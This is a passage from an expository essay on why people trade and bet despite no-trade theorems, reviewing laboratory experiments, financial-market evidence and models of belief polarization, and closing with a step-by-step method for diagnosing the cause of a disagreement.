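| Much noise, one person sees both clues and the other sees one | 23.5% | 11.5% |

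Subjects learned the no-trade result by losing money. They had not reasoned it out beforehand, since they began by trading about as often without the bonus as with it. After a loss they moved their buying and selling prices further apart, and where the clues mattered a lot, trade without the bonus almost stopped. When there is a lot of noise, a loss is easy to blame on bad luck, and they learned more slowly.

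The benchmark should also be above zero, because some people trade even when nobody has private information. When both people saw both clues, about one pair in ten still traded. Some may have disagreed about how the clues determined the value, and others may have been experimenting or bored. In the last 15 rounds, the trade rate was about 19 per cent in the noisy market and 12 per cent when both people saw both clues. Angrisani and colleagues could not show that the first rate was higher, and concluded that neglect of the other side's information explained little of the remaining trade. But with only five groups of eight people in each version, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

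*No Trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2007) reports an experiment in which experience helped much less. In it, 86 Princeton students played 20 rounds with changing partners. In each round a seller and a buyer each saw a private number from 0 to 100, and the asset was worth the average, the smaller or the larger of the two numbers, depending on the session. Because the two numbers together determined the value, attitudes to risk could not justify trade. The subjects traded 16 to 32 per cent of the time. The published version, *No trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2011), puts the range at 19 to 35 per cent. Carrillo and Palfrey found little evidence of learning. One possible reason is that their subjects met 20 partners in all and switched between buying and selling, while those of Angrisani and colleagues faced four partners in every round, or 120 pairings.

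The simplest and newest design is from Magnani and Oprea (2026). In *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, they gave 250 online subjects one object each, red or blue. One colour was worth $10 and the other $2, and each colour was equally likely to be the more valuable one. Each subject got a clue, correct 70 per cent of the time, about which colour was worth more. Subjects could then offer to swap objects with a partner who held the other colour. If both agreed, each paid a $2 fee.

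Suppose Ann holds red and her clue says "blue". Swapping seems to give her a 0.7 chance of gaining $8 and a 0.3 chance of losing $8, for an average gain of $1.20 after the fee. But if her partner agrees only after the clue "red", they swap only when their clues contradict each other. Each colour is then equally likely to be the valuable one, so she loses the fee on average. Yet 66 per cent of subjects in Ann's position agreed to swap. They had no feedback, so the figure reflects first reactions.

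This rate looks much higher than the others because it counts individual consents. A swap needs both people to consent, and their two clues point to the same colour 58 per cent of the time. If 15 per cent of people agree to swap even when their clue favours their own object, which is roughly what Magnani and Oprea observed, about 15 per cent of pairs would swap.

### Why do they bet?

The best-supported explanation is that people do not consider what they can infer from the other side's acceptance. Eyster and Rabin modeled this mistake in 2005 as *cursed equilibrium*. A fully cursed player knows how often the other side accepts but treats acceptance as unrelated to what the other side knows.

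This predicts that some of Carrillo and Palfrey's sellers will lose money on average when the asset is worth the average of the two numbers. A cursed buyer with the number b assumes that the seller's number averages 50, and so accepts any price up to 25 + b/2. A cursed seller with the number s thinks the asset is worth 25 + s/2 if she keeps it, and she maximises her expected profit by asking 50 + s/4. A seller with the number 40 therefore asks 60 for an asset she values at 45. But only buyers with 70 or more accept, and their numbers average 85, so the assets she sells are worth 62.5 on average and she loses an average of 2.5 per sale.

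In this model the average asking price is 62.5 and 25 per cent of pairs trade. In the experiment, sellers who made take-it-or-leave-it offers asked 61.5 on average, and 32 per cent of pairs traded. The sellers would have gained 13.9 points a round if every buyer had accepted, but they lost 4.6 points on each actual sale. The model fits the prices well but understates how often pairs trade, so something else must be increasing trade.

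Magnani and Oprea designed their experiment to separate the possible additions. They asked the same subjects what they would do in three situations that all come down to a pair of contradictory clues:

- **The partner's clue is hidden.** Ann has to infer it from the partner's consent. Here 66 per cent agreed to swap.
- **The partner's clue is visible,** Ann's own clue favours swapping and the partner's favours keeping. Here 32 per cent agreed.
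- **Both clues are visible and reversed,** so that Ann's own favours keeping and the partner's favours swapping. Here 18 per cent agreed.

Showing Ann the contradictory clue therefore removes 34 of the 66 points, the part that comes from failing to infer it. Another 14 points come from giving one's own clue more weight than someone else's equally good clue. The last 18 seem to come from careless or random choices. The division is approximate because one subject can make several of these mistakes at once. Magnani and Oprea estimate that up to 54 per cent of subjects skipped the inference.

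Swapping is unprofitable for Ann even if others choose carelessly. If partners sometimes agree at random, their consent is weaker evidence against swapping. At the 66 per cent and 15 per cent rates above, Ann's probability that swapping helps her, given consent, is about 0.58, but she still loses about 70 cents on average. *Geanakoplos and Sebenius model with noise* (Sonsino, 1998) had reached a similar conclusion in theory, that a small chance of others accepting by mistake does not, in general, overturn the result that somebody must eventually reject the bet.

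Overconfidence is a popular explanation in finance for why people trade. Someone who wrongly thinks her own signals are better than other people's has, in effect, a different prior about how signals arise. To test this explanation, Magnani and Oprea ran a version in which the quality of each person's clue depended on their score in a reasoning test. Among subjects who saw contradictory clues and whose own clue favoured swapping, the share who agreed to swap rose from 32 to 50 per cent. Many were overconfident, since 40 per cent expected to outscore their partner and only 22 per cent expected their partner to outscore them. But subjects who rated themselves above their partner were no more likely to overweight their own clue. This counts against overconfidence as the explanation, though not decisively, because a single guess at a score between 0 and 6 is a coarse measure of how much someone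 trusts their own judgement.

Explanations based on limited depth of reasoning have a more mixed record. On this view, people reason for only one or two steps, often because they expect others to stop sooner. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, found that people differ from one another, underestimate other players in some games, and make random errors, though fewer when errors cost more. Magnani and Oprea, by contrast, found that subjects who thought highly of their partner's ability neglected the partner's information as much as others did, and that people who did well on the reasoning test swapped slightly more often. In *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, by Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues, many subjects accepted bets that were unfavorable to the two players combined, even where both shallow reasoning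 and dislike of losses predict refusal.

The type of reasoning matters as well as the number of steps. An option is *strictly dominated* if another is better whatever the other player does, and *weakly dominated* if another is never worse and sometimes better. *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning* (Søvik, 2009) compared two betting games that require very similar steps, but only one of the games can be solved by eliminating strictly dominated options. This difference affected how subjects behaved.

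Some people never collect the information they need to work out the best choice. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, hid the payoffs on the screen and recorded which ones subjects uncovered with the mouse. Subjects often failed to look at payoffs they needed. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Attention and Strategic Behavior in Games with Private Information*, reports only modest movement towards equilibrium over 40 trials. Choices were similar at higher stakes. Søvik's 2004 subjects, who had more at stake, did bet less, but she had also changed how they made their decisions, which may explain the improvement.

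### Trade in financial markets

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot see what traders know or believe, but they can check whether the known reasons for trading could account for the volume of trading. The finance economist Stephen Ross thought in 1989 that they could not, because gradual portfolio balancing requires only modest trading. Kenneth French calculated that investors turned over their combined shareholdings more than twice in 2007.

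Suppose an investor with $60 in shares and $40 in bonds wants to keep 60 per cent of her wealth in shares. If shares rise by 20 per cent while bonds stay put, she has $72 of shares out of $112, and she must sell $4.80 of them, or about 7 per cent, to return to 60 per cent. Rebalancing of this kind is a small fraction of a turnover of 200 per cent. Turnover does overstate how often investors decide to trade, since a dealer who passes a share from a seller to a buyer trades it twice. Some trade also comes from fund managers who want their clients to see them doing something, a motive that Dow and Gorton analysed in 1997.

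Private information could explain the rest only if the people who trade on it make money at someone else's expense. In a 1999 study, Terrance Odean looked for such profits among customers of a discount broker. He excluded trades that customers might have made to raise cash, rebalance or reduce their tax. The remaining trades lost money even before trading costs, so these customers cannot have had valuable information on average. In a 2001 study of the Finnish stock market, Mark Grinblatt and Matti Keloharju found that investors were reluctant to sell at a loss, sold some shares for tax reasons, and responded to past returns.

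These studies are old, and the discount broker's customers were only one group of investors, but the studies show that much trading comes from neither hedging nor useful information. They cannot show which premise failed, because an investor who neglects the other side's information, one with an unusual prior and one who enjoys trading may all have the same record of losses. To tell these investors apart, researchers would have to ask what they expected before they traded and what they thought the other side knew.

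### When the same evidence moves opinions apart

Two people's opinions can move further apart after they see the same evidence. In an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same studies, and each side came away more convinced of its view. Such a change is sometimes an error in reasoning, depending on what else the people were unsure about.

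Take a yes-or-no question, and suppose that Ann and Ben agree on what the evidence means. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule says

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A is true / chance of the evidence if A is false).

If Ann and Ben agree on how likely the evidence is if A is true and if it is false, they multiply their odds on A by the same number. Their beliefs move in the same direction, but the gap between them can widen. Suppose Ann starts at 50 per cent and Ben at 1 per cent, and the evidence is nine times as likely if A is true as if it is false. Ann moves to 90 per cent and Ben to about 8, so the gap grows from 49 points to about 82, and neither has made a mistake. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that two Bayesians who agree on what the evidence means cannot move in opposite directions on a single question with finitely many ordered answers,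 even if their priors differ.

The two can move in opposite directions despite a common prior if they also have private information about something else. Suppose A has probability 1/2, and a source is equally likely to be always right or always wrong about whether A is true. Ann and Ben each get a private clue about which kind of source it is. Each clue is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other. The clues give no information about A, so both people assign it probability 1/2, and this is common knowledge.

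Now the source says "A" in front of both. It does so if A is true and the source is right, or if A is false and the source is wrong, so A is now true exactly when the source is right. If Ann's clue indicates that the source is right and Ben's that it is wrong, Ann's probability for A rises to 0.8 and Ben's falls to 0.2. The clues differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and whenever they do, one public statement takes two people with a common prior from open agreement to a gap of 60 points.

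The new opinions don't violate Aumann's theorem, because they are not common knowledge. When Ann says "0.8" and Ben says "0.2", each can infer the other's clue. The two clues cancel out, and both return to 1/2. If both clues indicate "right", exchanging opinions moves Ann and Ben from 0.8 to 16/17, or about 0.94, and if both indicate "wrong", from 0.2 to about 0.06.

Suppose instead that there are no clues, and that Ann has always thought the source 80 per cent likely to be right and Ben 20 per cent. The same statement again moves their beliefs to 0.8 and 0.2, but now their priors differ, and telling each other their opinions changes nothing. Their beliefs move identically after the statement in both cases, so nobody can tell which case it is without seeing what happens when the two people talk.

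Several papers use the same idea of a second uncertain question. According to *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026), Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave a simple example and experimental evidence, and Benoît and Dubra (2019) worked out which public signals can drive opinions apart in this way. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed that even a little uncertainty about what signals mean can leave two people's beliefs far apart after infinitely many signals.

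Danenberg asks whether the opinions of people with different priors can move apart on every question at once. Suppose Lena and Hugo consider whether the best economic policy is liberal or conservative, and ask the same about immigration policy.

| Best policies | Lena before | Lena after | Hugo before | Hugo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liberal | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Both conservative | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
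| Liberal on the economy only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

They then learn that the two answers match. On both issues, Lena's probability that the liberal policy is best rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and Hugo's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. If no later public evidence distinguishes "both liberal" from "both conservative", they stay apart forever. But both now give a higher probability than before to "both liberal" and to "both conservative". Danenberg proved that two people who agree on what a public signal means cannot move apart on all such combinations at once.

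Lena and Hugo could hold these opinions even with a common prior. Suppose both start by giving each combination probability 1/4. For each person, a helper picks one of the two issues at random and reports its answer without naming the issue. The report is correct with probability 3/4. Someone who hears "liberal" then has exactly Lena's opinions, and someone who hears "conservative" has Hugo's. If Lena and Hugo formed their opinions this way, they can return to 1/2 on each issue by telling each other what they heard.

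A less familiar source of disagreement is information that came about in a way nobody knows. In Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid's *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2026), people may start from the same prior and accept the same information, but the information restricts their probabilities instead of ruling out states. Each person moves to the permitted probability closest to the prior. For ordinary events this can reproduce Bayes' rule, but the many ways to measure "closest" sometimes give different answers.

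Suppose Ann and Ben both put a patient's risk of heart disease at 12.9 per cent, and a calculator gives either 9 or 17 per cent, depending on a factor they know nothing about. Ann compares percentage points, so she picks 9, which is 3.9 points away, over 17, which is 4.1 away. Ben uses relative entropy, a measure from information theory, by which 17 is slightly closer. They end up 8 points apart. If they shared a probability for the unknown factor, they could use it to average the two figures and agree. Aumann's common prior would include such a probability, so sharing a prior about the patient's heart disease alone is not enough for his theorem.

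Dominiak and colleagues also prove that if any assumption about how messages arise is allowed, almost any change of opinion is consistent with Bayes' rule. We therefore cannot prove from a single change of opinion that someone has updated badly, unless we know what they thought the message meant.

How a person would respond to each possible result is better evidence of non-Bayesian updating, because a Bayesian cannot expect news to raise her probability on average. Someone at 70 per cent who would move to 80 after a favourable study and to 75 after an unfavourable one breaks this rule, whatever probability she gives to each result. Readers of the death penalty studies would also break it if they moved towards their own side whichever result they read.

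### From an observed gap to its cause

If two people share a common prior and update correctly, their opinions can differ only if they have different information and those opinions are not common knowledge. We can remove these conditions one at a time and see whether the two people still disagree.

1. **Check the question.** Write down the event, the deadline and a number from each person. Two people who mean different things by "a recession" have no gap to explain.
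2. **Have them exchange probabilities** until the figures settle, and allow several rounds, since a repeated figure can still be informative. If the gap closes, its cause was private information that they had not yet compared.
3. **Have them show each other their evidence.** If the gap closes only now, they had doubted each other's figures or could not interpret them. Do this after the exchange of probabilities, because once they have seen the evidence, we can't find out whether the figures alone would have been enough.
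4. **Ask for the ingredients.** Each person states their probability before the evidence, and how likely the evidence was if A is true and if it is false. Someone who started at 50 per cent and considers the evidence three times as likely if A is true should be at 75. If she says 90, she has updated wrongly. If both people's figures follow from their own ingredients and the ingredients differ, their priors differ, either about A or about what the evidence means. It is best to ask before the evidence arrives, because people can adjust their answers afterwards to fit their conclusion.
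5. **Pay each person for accuracy, in private.** One suitable payment is a dollar minus the squared error, where the error is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who believes 20 per cent expects 84 cents by saying so and 48 cents by saying 80. A figure that changes under this payment was partly serving another purpose, such as loyalty or salesmanship.
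6. **For a trade, ask whether they would still want it if they could see the other side's information.** If they would, and both expect the same value, they are sharing risk, meeting a need or enjoying themselves.

If a bet between the two people replaces the payment for accuracy, a sincere person may refuse it because of what the other's acceptance would reveal, as the no-trade theorem implies. A payment from a third party avoids this problem, but answers can still misrepresent beliefs if someone dislikes risk, which pulls their answer towards 50 per cent, or already stands to gain or lose money from the event.

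The example of the source shows how the tests distinguish causes that look alike. In each row, the source has said "A", Ann says 80 per cent and Ben says 20 per cent.

| Cause | After they exchange probabilities | After they show their evidence | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private clues they have not compared | Both at 50% | Both at 50% | None needed |
| Private clues, but each doubts the other's figures | Still about 80% and 20% | Both at 50% | Each accepts the other's clue but not the other's number |
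| Different priors about the source, and no clues | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | They already differed about the source before it spoke |
| Ben updates wrongly | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Ben says the source is probably right, which implies a high figure |
| Ben has another motive | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Ben's figure rises when he answers in private for money |

Real cases often combine several of these. The hardest to separate are different priors and evidence that people can't put into words. After a doctor with 30 years of practice and a colleague have both read the whole file, her probability estimate may stay 20 points above his without her being able to say why. Her record can help. Her colleague can look at past cases in which she departed from what he concluded from the file, and check whether the outcomes went in her direction. If they did, she has information that the file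 does not contain, and he should give her estimate some weight even without an explanation. If they did not, her extra confidence probably comes from her prior or from an error. To find out which, he can ask her for the ingredients of her estimate on the next case, before the results come in.
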